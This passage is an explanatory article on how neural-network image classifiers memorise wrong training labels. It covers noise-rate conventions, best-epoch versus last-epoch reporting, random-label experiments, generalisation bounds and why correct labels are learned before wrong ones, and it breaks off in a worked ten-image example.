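# How neural networks memorise wrong training labels, and how their own predictions can limit the damage

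## Training a classifier when some labels are wrong

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat, chicken or dog. Most classifiers today are neural networks, whose output depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train a network by running it on many labelled pictures and adjusting the parameters until its predictions match the labels.

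Some of those labels are usually wrong. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) point out in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* that experts cannot check every picture in a large collection, so developers often pay non-experts to label the pictures or use a search keyword as the label for whatever pictures it returns. In *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) cite reports that between 8.0% and 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are wrong. Researchers call such errors label noise, which affects only the labels and not the pictures.

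Wrong labels matter because a large network can fit them. At first, in a phase called early learning, the network picks up the pattern that the correct labels share, and it predicts the true class even for many mislabelled pictures. With further training, it gradually learns to output the wrong labels for those pictures. This is called memorisation, and it lowers accuracy on new pictures. Much of the research on label noise is about prolonging early learning, and one family of methods does this by training the network partly on its own predictions.

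### How a label moves a prediction

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit. A higher logit means a more likely class, but logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. A worked example in Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, has three classes (cat, chicken, dog) and a picture with logits z = (1.0, 2.2, 0.3). The softmax function turns these into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum:

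pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which gives p = (0.21, 0.69, 0.10). The network predicts chicken, with 69% confidence.

Training needs a measure of how badly this prediction fits the label. This is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the labelled class. If the label is chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37. If the label is dog, it is −log 0.10, or about 2.30. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, uses gradient descent to minimise the average loss over all the training examples. For each parameter, the software calculates how fast the loss would rise if the parameter increased, then moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Each step uses a small random batch of examples, and one pass through the whole training set is called an epoch.

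Now write the label as a vector y with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere, so that chicken is (0, 1, 0). The loss is L = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ. Putting in the softmax formula, and using the fact that the entries of y sum to 1, gives the gradient with respect to the logits in one line:

∂L/∂zⱼ = ∂/∂zⱼ [ log Σₖ exp(zₖ) − Σₖ yₖzₖ ] = pⱼ − yⱼ

The gradient is the prediction minus the label. For a picture labelled chicken it is (0.21, −0.31, 0.10), so a step against the gradient raises the chicken logit and lowers the other two.

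Suppose the picture shows a chicken but somebody labelled it dog. Then p − y = (0.21, 0.69, −0.90). A step of size 1, applied directly to the logits for illustration, changes them to about (0.79, 1.51, 1.20). The probability of chicken drops from 0.69 to 0.45, and that of dog rises from 0.10 to 0.33. The wrong label raises the dog logit by 0.90, whereas the correct label raised the chicken logit by only 0.31, because the network had given dog a much lower probability than chicken. As the probability a network assigns to the true class increases, a wrong label changes the logits more and a correct label changes them less.

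In a real network, the step changes parameters shared by all pictures, not the logits of a single picture. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) gives the gradient with respect to these parameters. It is an average over the training examples, where each example contributes p − y multiplied by a matrix that describes how the parameters affect its logits. The label enters only through p − y, so a wrong label does its damage through that term, and a remedy can act on the same term.

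The derivation holds for any target y whose probabilities sum to 1. The target is the distribution that the loss pulls the prediction towards. A hard target puts all the probability on one class, as in (0, 1, 0), and a soft target spreads it over several, as in (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). For both, the gradient is the prediction minus the target, so it is zero when the two are equal.

### Spoiling good labels on purpose

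Nobody knows exactly which labels are wrong in a dataset collected from the web. Most experiments therefore start from a dataset with reliable labels and corrupt some of them, so the experimenter knows which labels are wrong and what they should be. The test images keep their correct labels.

Researchers who train classifiers with wrong labels mostly use a few standard image collections. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. CIFAR-100 is the same size but has 100 classes, so each class has 500 training images. The most commonly used version of ImageNet is far bigger, with 1,000 classes and more than a million training photographs.

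It matters how the wrong labels arise. Patrini and colleagues describe this with a transition matrix T, whose entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that a picture of true class i gets label j. Under symmetric noise, the new label is drawn uniformly at random, whatever the true class. Asymmetric noise depends on the true class, usually to imitate plausible confusions. *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) uses a typical scheme. On CIFAR-10, it relabels some trucks as automobiles, some birds as airplanes and some deer as horses, and swaps some cat and dog labels. On CIFAR-100, it moves labels between classes within the same group of five related ones.

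Both kinds treat all pictures of a class alike. Human annotators do not, since a blurred cat is easier to get wrong than a sharp one. Instance-dependent noise allows for this by letting the probability of an error vary with the picture. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, generate it with a second network that they train on clean data. They give each picture its own probability of relabelling, strike out the true class from the second network's prediction, and draw the false label from what remains. A picture of a mole that looks a little like a melanoma is then likely to receive that label and not some random one. (Datasets whose errors arose naturally are the real check on all of these recipes.)

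### What "40% noise" counts

The noise rate is the share of training examples that the experimenter selects for relabelling, which may differ from the share of labels that end up wrong.

*Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) describes two conventions for symmetric noise. In the first, the new label is drawn only from the other classes, so every relabelled example is wrong. In the second, it is drawn from all C classes, so it matches the true label one time in C on average. With a noise rate η, the share of wrong labels under the second convention is η(C − 1)/C. With ten classes, relabelling 40% of the examples makes 0.4 × 9/10 = 36% of the labels wrong. The share is 39.6% with 100 classes and 20% with two.

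The gap grows with the noise rate. At a rate of 90% on ten classes, drawing the new label from all classes leaves 19% of the labels correct, against 9% for each wrong class, so the true class remains the most common label. If the draw excludes the true label, the true class and each wrong class all get 10%, so the labels carry no information. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, relabelled every image in MNIST both ways, a rate of 100%. When the new label could equal the true one, test accuracy was 10.1%, which is chance. When it could not, test accuracy was 0.5%, because the network had learned from the labels which digit each image was not.

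Papers do not always make clear which convention they follow. *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) states that in its main results the new label may equal the true one, and it reports the other variant in an appendix. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) names both variants but gives the probability as η/(C − 1) for each, although the correct value is η/C when the new label may equal the true one. Ma and colleagues make the same mistake.

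Papers usually apply the asymmetric noise rate within each affected class, and the CIFAR-10 recipe above affects only five of the ten classes (truck, bird, deer, cat and dog). "40% asymmetric noise" on CIFAR-10 therefore makes about 20% of all labels wrong, with the errors concentrated in those five classes. At a rate of 50%, the labels would no longer separate cats from dogs at all, so experiments tend to stop at 40%.

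### Four different fractions

Papers on label noise plot several quantities that are easy to confuse. Accuracy on the noisy training labels is the share of training pictures for which the network predicts the given label, whether or not that label is correct. Clean test accuracy is the share of unseen, correctly labelled pictures that the network classifies correctly. Two other quantities cover only the mislabelled training pictures. The memorised fraction is the share for which the network predicts the wrong label it was given, and the retained fraction is the share for which it predicts the true class.

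Baygorrea and Gomes tracked all four for a small network on MNIST, with 40% symmetric noise and new labels that never equalled the true ones. After five epochs, accuracy on the noisy training labels was 59.1%, but the network predicted the true class for 95.7% of the mislabelled digits and the wrong label for at most 3%. After 200 epochs, accuracy on the noisy labels had risen to 98.7%, the memorised fraction was 98.0%, and clean test accuracy had fallen from a peak of 96.5% to 65.9%. The network was better when its training accuracy was low, as expected, since a perfect classifier would score 60% when 40% of the labels are wrong.

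The same effect can hide wrong labels from anyone who compares the labels with a fully trained model's predictions. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with human labels, 39.4% of which were wrong in the sample they examined. The network's predictions disagreed with 39.5% of the labels after two epochs, but with only 0.6% after 40 epochs, so the labels would have looked almost entirely correct.

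The memorised and retained fractions need not add up to one, since the network may predict a third class. In the MNIST experiment at 80% noise, it did so for 36% of the mislabelled digits around epoch 16 and for 3% at the end. A prediction can also match a wrong label without the network having fitted that example. When Baygorrea and Gomes changed 40% of the labels of each digit to the next digit up, the memorised fraction was already 21% after one epoch. They estimated that 19% would have matched even if the predictions were unrelated to which examples were mislabelled, because the network was confusing neighbouring digits in general. Under symmetric noise up to 80%, this chance level was about 2% or less, so the raw fraction is a fair measure there.

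### Best epoch and last epoch

Clean test accuracy rises and then falls during training, so the result of a single run depends heavily on when it is measured. "Best" normally means the highest test accuracy at any epoch. "Last" means the accuracy when training ends or, in *DivideMix*, the average over the final ten epochs. The figures below are all for standard training with cross-entropy.

| Dataset and noise | Can the new label equal the true one? | Best (%) | Last (%) | Source |
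|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 40% symmetric | No | 96.5 | 65.9 | Baygorrea and Gomes |
| MNIST, 80% symmetric | No | 86.3 | 20.0 | Baygorrea and Gomes |
| CIFAR-10, 50% symmetric | Yes | 79.4 | 57.9 | Li, Socher and Hoi |
| CIFAR-10, 80% symmetric | Yes | 62.9 | 26.1 | Li, Socher and Hoi |
| CIFAR-10, 40% asymmetric | No | 85.0 | 72.3 | Li, Socher and Hoi |
| CIFAR-100, 20% symmetric | Yes | 62.0 | 61.8 | Li, Socher and Hoi |

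Reporting the best epoch's result amounts to using clean test labels to choose when to stop training, and a developer with a noisy dataset does not have those labels. It also leaves out any damage memorisation did after that epoch. The last epoch's result includes that damage, but it depends on how long the researchers chose to train. Comparing one paper's best result with another's last result is worse than using either measure for both, because a method identical to the baseline would appear to gain 36.8 points on CIFAR-10 at 80% noise.

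Smaller mismatches can still reverse a ranking. Liu and colleagues compared DivideMix with their own method, ELR+, which uses the network's past predictions as targets. They tested on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise, where the new label could equal the true one. DivideMix reached 93.2% accuracy at its best epoch. ELR+ reached 93.3% at its best epoch, but 91.1% when they chose the epoch using separate validation data. Papers still differ in which epoch they report. *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reports the last epoch, while *Moment-Guided Optimizers for Noisy Deep Learning* (2026) reports test accuracy at the epoch with the highest validation accuracy.

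Choosing the epoch on validation data is the option closest to practice, and it can work even when the validation labels are as noisy as the rest. Take symmetric noise at rate η with the true label excluded, and a network with clean accuracy a on pictures outside its training set. Its expected accuracy against their noisy labels is

(1 − η)a + η(1 − a)/(C − 1)

since a wrong prediction matches a random wrong label one time in C − 1. With ten classes and η = 0.4 this is 0.6a + 0.044(1 − a), which goes up whenever a does. Apart from sampling error, then, the two accuracies peak at the same epoch. In the runs that *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) plots, at 20% noise, the epoch with the best noisy validation accuracy came within a fraction of a percentage point of the best clean test accuracy.

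Ma and colleagues found a similar result for standard training on PathMNIST, a set of tissue images in nine classes, with 50% symmetric noise. The network scored 93.8% at the best epoch, 93.0% at the epoch chosen using noisy validation labels, and 52.3% at the end. Choosing the epoch this way worked less well for Co-teaching, a method that trains two networks side by side. It gave 87.7%, compared with 92.8% at the best epoch, and the result varied a good deal from run to run.

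## Networks can fit labels that carry no information

In most of the experiments described so far, the labels still carried some information about the images. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, removed that information by giving every training image a label drawn at random from all the classes. Standard networks trained on these labels still fitted nearly all of them. An ordinary image classifier therefore has enough capacity to memorise nearly all the wrong labels in its training set, and standard training leads it to do so.

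### The randomisation tests

On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, which slide small filters across the image. They also used multilayer perceptrons, which take the image as a plain list of numbers. Each network had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters, or at least 24 for each of the 50,000 training images. When they replaced an image's label at random, the new label could equal the true one.

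The table gives accuracies in per cent for networks trained without data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and flips) or weight decay (a penalty on large parameters).

| Network | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalisation | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
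| AlexNet | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Perceptron, one hidden layer | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

When Inception was trained on true labels, random cropping raised its test accuracy to about 89%. Every network trained on random labels scored at chance on the test set, because those labels carried no information about the images.

The researchers used the same settings for the random labels as for the true ones. With random labels, the loss took longer to start falling but then fell quickly, and training took longer only by a small constant factor. Each image kept the same random label throughout training, so the label pulled the network's prediction in the same direction in every epoch.

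ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, was a harder test. A full-size Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels and scored 0.11% on the test images, where chance is 0.1%. The same network trained on the true labels without regularisers scored 59.80%. With both weight decay and dropout switched on, the network still fitted 91% of the random labels.

Zhang and colleagues also altered the images. In separate experiments, they shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, shuffled each image's pixels differently, and replaced the images with Gaussian noise. The networks still reached zero training error. They started fitting noise images sooner than photographs with random labels, perhaps because two noise images differ more than two photographs of cats do.

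In the version closest to ordinary label noise, each CIFAR-10 image received a random label with probability p, and this label could again equal the true one. As p increased, training error stayed at zero while test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. At intermediate p, the networks had evidently learned from the correct labels and also fitted the wrong ones (the next section covers the order in which this happens).

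### Why guarantees based on capacity fail

Statistical learning theory tries to guarantee that a model's error on new data will not be much higher than its training error. The classical approach measures how flexible the model is, since an inflexible model is unlikely to fit a large training set by luck. One such measure is Rademacher complexity. Take a problem with two classes, written +1 and −1, and give the n training images random labels σᵢ. Find the parameter setting whose predictions h(xᵢ) match those labels best, and take the share of matches minus the share of mismatches. The average over all random labellings is the complexity:

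ℛ = E[ max over h of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢh(xᵢ) ]

A model that can make only one set of predictions has ℛ = 0, and a model that can fit every labelling has ℛ = 1. The guarantee, in the form that Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) give in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + ℛ + 3√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

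Here "test error" means the expected error on new data. For 50,000 images and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.018. The random-label experiment comes close to measuring ℛ directly, and Zhang and colleagues note that two-class versions of the task behave the same way, so ℛ is about 1. With zero training error, the bound therefore guarantees only that test error is at most about 101.8%, which holds for any classifier because error cannot exceed 100%.

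The VC dimension is another classical measure that fails for the same reason. It is the largest number of points that a model can label in every possible way. Uniform stability instead measures how much the result of the training algorithm can change when one training example changes. It does not depend on the labels, so it has the same value for true and random labels.

Inception's test error exceeded its training error by 14 percentage points with true labels and by 90 with random ones, even though the architecture, number of parameters and optimiser were the same. Any upper bound on this gap that depends only on those three things must hold for both runs, so it cannot be below 90 points.

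Researchers disagree about how much follows from this. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a "precise formal measure under which these enormous models are simple", and in 2021 they republished the work as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, concludes more narrowly that bounds based on architecture alone are usually too weak, but that this does not mean networks cannot generalise.

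Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that such a measure had existed for decades. It depends on how far the trained network can be compressed, and not on what the architecture could have fitted. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the trained network, given its architecture. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((K log 2 + log(1/δ)) / 2n)

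This bound does distinguish random labels from true ones. A network that reproduces 50,000 random ten-class labels in effect contains the list of labels, and no program can compress that list much below 50,000 × log₂10, or about 166,000 bits. The square root is then at least 1.07, and since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound rules nothing out. With true labels, K can be far smaller. Wilson cites a bound of this kind that guarantees, with at least 95% probability, an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

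Wilson also shows that models other than neural networks behave this way. A Gaussian process, a much older kind of statistical model, can fit CIFAR-10 with altered labels perfectly, and its accuracy on new images falls gradually as more labels are altered.

Wilson seems to be right about the bound, and both sides agree that Rademacher complexity and VC dimension fail here. But the compression bound is computed from the trained network, so it can certify that training found a simple solution without explaining why. Wilson calls it an open question why larger models seem biased towards compressible solutions.

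### A small network that fits any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that fitting arbitrary labels takes surprisingly little. For any n different images, each consisting of d numbers, there is a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters that outputs any desired value for each image. The network is

f(z) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(a·z − bⱼ, 0)

where z is the image, a is a list of d numbers, and there are n thresholds bⱼ and n weights wⱼ. The construction has three steps:

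1. Choose a so that the products xᵢ = a·zᵢ are all different, and number the images in increasing order of xᵢ.
2. Place one threshold just below each product, so that b₁ < x₁ < b₂ < x₂ and so on.
3. Solve for the weights one at a time. The j-th term is zero for every image before the j-th, so the first image's output depends only on w₁, the second's only on w₁ and w₂, and so on. Each new weight can correct the output for its own image without disturbing the earlier ones.

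Suppose three images have products 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the arbitrary labels are 1, 0 and 1. The first image requires 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2. The second requires 1.5 × 2 + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6. The third requires 2.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 6 + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 10. The network now fits all three labels exactly. For a new image with a product of 2.5, halfway between an image labelled 0 and one labelled 1, the network outputs −2.

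A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so about 103,000 parameters are enough to fit the whole training set. The small Inception network has 16 times as many.

Later constructions need far fewer parameters. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) showed that √n parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to fit n points if the points are not too close together and the network stores its weights to very high precision. This result requires the labels to come from a fixed list of classes. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) explains that if the labels can be any real numbers in an interval, the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to n, as it does in the 2n + d construction.

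These proofs show that suitable parameters exist, but not that gradient descent will find them. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on random labels and found that the networks could store about 0.785 bits per parameter. If convolutional networks can store a similar amount, they need about 210,000 parameters to fit a random labelling of CIFAR-10, which contains 166,000 bits. Every network in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had more than a million parameters.

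### What a memorising network has learned

A network that fits random labels might still follow some rule on new images, such as giving each one the label of the most similar training image. Separately trained networks that followed this rule and measured similarity in the same way would make the same predictions.

In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with the same random labels, varying only the initial parameters, and found that the networks' predictions disagreed. A random label could equal the true one. They measured disagreement as the entropy of the networks' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. This is zero when all the networks predict the same distribution, and largest when each network is certain but their choices are spread evenly over the classes.

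On the training images, the networks disagreed more for a while, then hardly at all once they had fitted the labels. On new images, their disagreement kept growing and each network became increasingly confident, but accuracy stayed near chance. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed little on either set. High confidence on a new image is therefore no evidence that a network has learned anything relevant to it, which matters for any method that uses predictions as training targets.

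The 20 networks disagreed on new photographs somewhat less than equally confident networks would if they guessed independently. When Attri and Guth replaced the photographs with random pixels, the disagreement closely matched independent guessing. The networks trained on photographs may therefore still have had a little in common.

*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) had earlier reported a similar pattern inside the networks. The study compared the layers of five networks trained on true CIFAR-10 labels and five trained on one fixed set of random labels. The early layers were about equally similar across all ten. In the later layers, the random-label networks differed from one another as much as from the networks trained on true labels.

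Even when the labels are random, the early layers learn real properties of the images. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, found that the first-layer filters line up with the directions in which small patches of the images vary most. They then trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and continued training it on 25,000 different images. With a suitable initial weight scale and number of random classes, it learned the second set faster than a network starting from scratch, even when the second set had true labels. With a different scale and number of classes, it learned more slowly. In both cases, its final test accuracy on true labels was lower than that of the network trained from scratch.

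With data augmentation, a network can learn useful features even from random labels. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, trained ResNet18, a common convolutional network, on random CIFAR-10 labels. They then removed its last layers and classified each test image by the true labels of the 20 training images with the most similar internal features. Without augmentation, accuracy was 12.4%, below the 40.6% from an untrained network. With random crops, flips, colour changes and blends of two images, accuracy was 76.2%, although the full network still fitted all the random labels. Training on true labels with the same augmentation gave 91.3%.

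Anagnostidis and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity. The network trains on a new version of each image in every epoch and cannot store a label for each version separately, so it has to recognise different versions as the same picture. The features it needs for this also help tell classes apart. Only the last layers fit the random labels, so the earlier layers can learn good features even when every label is random and the network's predictions are useless.

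Networks can also store individual images when they are trained on correct labels. Becker and colleagues trained a vision transformer on the true ImageNet labels and gave each training image a second, random label. They added a single layer that learned to predict the random label from the network's final features, without influencing the rest of the network. By the end of training, this layer was right for about 70% of the images, but it failed when the features came from an untrained network. They then penalised the main network whenever the added layer succeeded. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 points on ImageNet but fell on CIFAR-100, so storing individual images is not always harmful when the labels are correct.

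### Do larger datasets take longer to memorise?

If a network memorised each random label separately, the number of times it had to see an image would not depend on how many other images there were. Attri and Guth tested this on subsets of CIFAR-10 with between 3,125 and 50,000 images. They counted the epochs until training accuracy reached 95%, which is also the number of times the network had seen each image. At a fixed batch size and learning rate, the count t fell as the number of images n grew, and it closely followed

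t(n) = a + b/n

The constant b was nearly the same for all three kinds of data, between 72,000 and 78,000. The table shows what the formula implies when b is 75,000.

| Training data | a | Epochs, 3,125 images | Epochs, 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | 34 | 12 |
| Random labels | 34.7 | 59 | 36 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53 | 31 |

A fall is unsurprising for true labels, since each new example of a cat helps the network learn the others. It is surprising for random labels, and Attri and Guth conclude that the network does not learn labels independently of one another, even when they are arbitrary. They do not identify the mechanism.

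The formula suggests a fairly mundane explanation. With 108 images per batch, b/n epochs amount to b/108 updates, or about 700, whatever the size of the dataset. This looks like a fixed number of updates that every network needs to move away from its initial parameters, and a small dataset takes more epochs to supply them. If so, the images need not help one another at all. Attri and Guth also ran a version in which batch size and learning rate grew with the dataset, so that each epoch had the same number of updates. The number of epochs needed for random labels still fell as the dataset grew, so this initial phase would have to depend on the size of the updates as well as their number. The evidence is thin either way, because each curve rests on five dataset sizes with one run at each.

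Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) had reported the opposite trend in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. For networks with 4,096 hidden units per layer, the number of epochs needed to reach 100% training accuracy rose with the size of the dataset, a little for real data and much more for noisy data. They made the noisy data by replacing some of the images with Gaussian noise, so it did not contain label noise in the sense used here.

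Both findings imply that the total amount of training increases with the number of images. Multiplying Attri and Guth's formula by n gives an + b image presentations, which for random labels is about 180,000 with 3,125 images and 1.8 million with 50,000. But the findings still disagree about the number of epochs, which Arpit and colleagues also counted and found to rise even for real data.

Song and Ye's results support those of Arpit and colleagues. The number of epochs their transformers needed to fit random labels was roughly 12.1 × exp(11.1f), where f is the share of the network's capacity that the labels would fill. That gives 21 epochs at f = 0.05 and about 3,100 at f = 0.5. A larger dataset fills more of the same network, so it takes more epochs. The curve is nearly flat when f is small, so a start-up period could account for most of the training time in a very large network. This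 cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Arpit and colleagues' networks were also very large for their datasets.

The two results conflict on whether the number of epochs rises or falls as the dataset grows, but they come from different networks, data and training settings, and neither looks like a general law. Attri and Guth's random-pixel runs, the closest match to Arpit and colleagues' noise, show how much the settings matter. The number of epochs fell as the dataset grew when the batch size was fixed. When batch size and learning rate grew with the dataset, larger datasets lost this advantage, and the networks trained on 12,500 images or more did not fit all of their labels within 100 epochs.

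## Why true labels are learned first and wrong ones later

Networks trained on images learn the correct labels first and memorise the wrong ones later because of how the gradients of different examples combine. Images of one class share features, so the gradients from their correct labels add up, while the gradients from random wrong labels mostly cancel. A network large enough to memorise every wrong label could in principle fit all its labels at the same pace, so capacity alone doesn't explain the order.

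### Simple patterns come first

Arpit and colleagues found early evidence that networks learn shared patterns before individual examples. They trained a small network for one epoch 100 times, each time with new initial parameters and a new order of images, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With true labels, it got many images right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. When Gaussian noise replaced the images, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would produce. With random labels on real images, they varied more than that, but less than with true labels. An image that the network classifies correctly in nearly every run presumably fits a pattern that many other images share.

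They then measured how complicated the network's predictions became during training. They called an image critical if changing each pixel value by at most r could alter the predicted class. The critical sample ratio is the share of validation images that are critical. They set r to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255, a change too small for a person to notice. A high ratio means that the boundaries between predicted classes run close to many images, as they would if the network had formed small regions around single examples. Their search could miss some critical images, so the measured ratio is a lower bound.

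Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in different runs, and a random label could match the true one. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy was high. It then fell, and the critical sample ratio rose steeply, as the network fitted the remaining labels. The network evidently needed a more complicated function to fit the wrong labels than to fit the correct ones. These results show that the correct labels are learned first, but they don't explain why gradient descent finds the simple function first.

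### The course of training, epoch by epoch

Baygorrea and Gomes measured when the two phases occurred on MNIST, using a network with two hidden layers of 512 units. The label noise always replaced the true label with a different one. The figures below are averages over ten runs at each noise rate. The second column covers only the mislabelled training digits, and the last three give the epoch at which the network had memorised the stated share of the wrong labels.

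| Noise rate | True class predicted at epoch 5 | Epoch of best test accuracy | 10% memorised | 50% memorised | 90% memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% | 5.6 | 11.0 | 18.2 | 44.2 |
| 40% | 95.7% | 4.9 | 12.0 | 20.1 | 44.5 |
| 60% | 93.8% | 4.1 | 11.8 | 20.9 | 49.8 |
| 80% | 82.8% | 3.1 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 71.8 |

With 80% of the labels wrong, the network still predicted the true class for 83% of the mislabelled digits at epoch 5. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6, well before the network had memorised a tenth of the wrong labels.

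The noise rate had surprisingly little effect on when memorisation happened. The network had fitted half of the wrong labels by epoch 18 when there were 12,000 of them, and by epoch 23 when there were 48,000. Only fitting the last of the wrong labels took much longer at 80% noise. An epoch was about 235 updates, so test accuracy peaked after roughly 700 to 1,300 updates, and the network had memorised half of the wrong labels after 4,300 to 5,500.

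Baygorrea and Gomes repeated the runs with a different optimiser, a falling learning rate and weight decay, and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. In every variant, test accuracy peaked early and then declined, and the peak tended to come sooner at higher noise rates. These experiments all used small networks and easy data, but Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in ResNet-34, a much deeper network, on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise.

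### How the pulls of one class add up

Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin (2023), in *On Emergence of Clean-Priority Learning in Early Stopped Neural Networks*, traced the order to the gradients of single examples. With two classes, labelled 0 and 1, a network needs only one logit h, and it outputs a probability f for class 1. Each example's contribution to the parameter gradient, p − y multiplied by a matrix, then reduces to

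(f − y) ∇h

where ∇h is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise this example's logit. This direction depends only on the image, while the factor in front is negative for y = 1 and positive for y = 0.

Similar images have similar ∇h. For an extremely wide two-layer network with random initial parameters, Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin derived an exact formula that takes the angle between two images, treated as lists of numbers, and gives the angle between their ∇h. Images 30° apart have ∇h about 37° apart, and images at right angles have ∇h about 81° apart. Images in the same class usually resemble each other more than they resemble other images, so their gradients point in roughly the same direction and add up.

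A wrong label flips the sign of the factor and so reverses the gradient. When the researchers summed the gradients of all the mislabelled examples of a class, the total pointed almost exactly opposite to the total for the correctly labelled ones. As long as correct labels are in the majority, their total gradient is larger, and the mislabelled examples only shorten the step. Early updates therefore move the network towards the true class for both groups, which lowers the loss on nearly every correctly labelled example and raises it on nearly every mislabelled one.

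With more than two classes, random wrong labels also disagree with each other. Take ten images of one class in a ten-class problem, and an untrained network that gives every class a probability of 0.1. Each image pushes the logits by y − p, so the ten images together push each logit by the number of labels for that class minus 1. Suppose seven labels are correct and the other three name three different classes:

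- The true class gets a push of 7 − 1 = 6.
- Each of the three wrong classes gets 1 − 1 = 0.
- Each of the remaining six classes gets 0 − 1 = −1.

If all three wrong labels were for the same class, that class would get a push of 2. Asymmetric noise disrupts early learning more than symmetric noise at the same rate because its errors also add up.

The same sum explains how a network can learn when 80% of its labels are wrong. If two labels in ten are correct, the true class gets a push of 1. The eight wrong labels are spread over nine classes, so each wrong class gets an average push of −0.11. With only ten images, a wrong class could easily get three labels by chance, more than the true class has. But MNIST has about 6,000 images of each digit, so about 1,200 would have the true label and only about 530 would have any particular wrong label.

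The shared push stops once the average prediction for the class matches the average label. With ten classes and 40% of labels replaced evenly by the other nine, this happens when the network gives the true class a probability of 0.6 and each wrong class 0.044. The network now predicts the true class for nearly every image, including the mislabelled ones. It can lower the loss further only by making different predictions for images of the same class.

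### Ten images, three of them mislabelled

A small example shows the turn from one phase to the other. Ten images all belong to class A, but three of them have the label B. Each image has a shared feature with value 1 and a private feature with value 0.5 that no other image has. The model has one weight w for the shared feature and one weight qᵢ for each private feature, and it gives image i a probability of A equal to

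pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−w − 0.5qᵢ))

All the weights start at zero, so every pᵢ starts at 0.5. Gradient descent on the summed loss, with a step size of 0.2, changes them by

w ← w + 0.2 Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)

qᵢ ← qᵢ + 0.1 (yᵢ − pᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 for an image labelled A and 0 for one labelled B. In the first step, the seven correct labels push w up by 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 and the three wrong ones push it down by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, before multiplying by the step size. The weight rises to 0.4, and the model now favours A for all ten images. Continuing in the same way gives:

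| Step | P(A), labelled A | P(A), labelled B | Push on w from correct labels | Push on w from wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 3.5 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 60% | 59% | 2.8 | −1.8 |
| 4 | 70% | 65% | 2.1 | −2.0 |
| About 31 | 79% | 50% | 1.5 | −1.5 |

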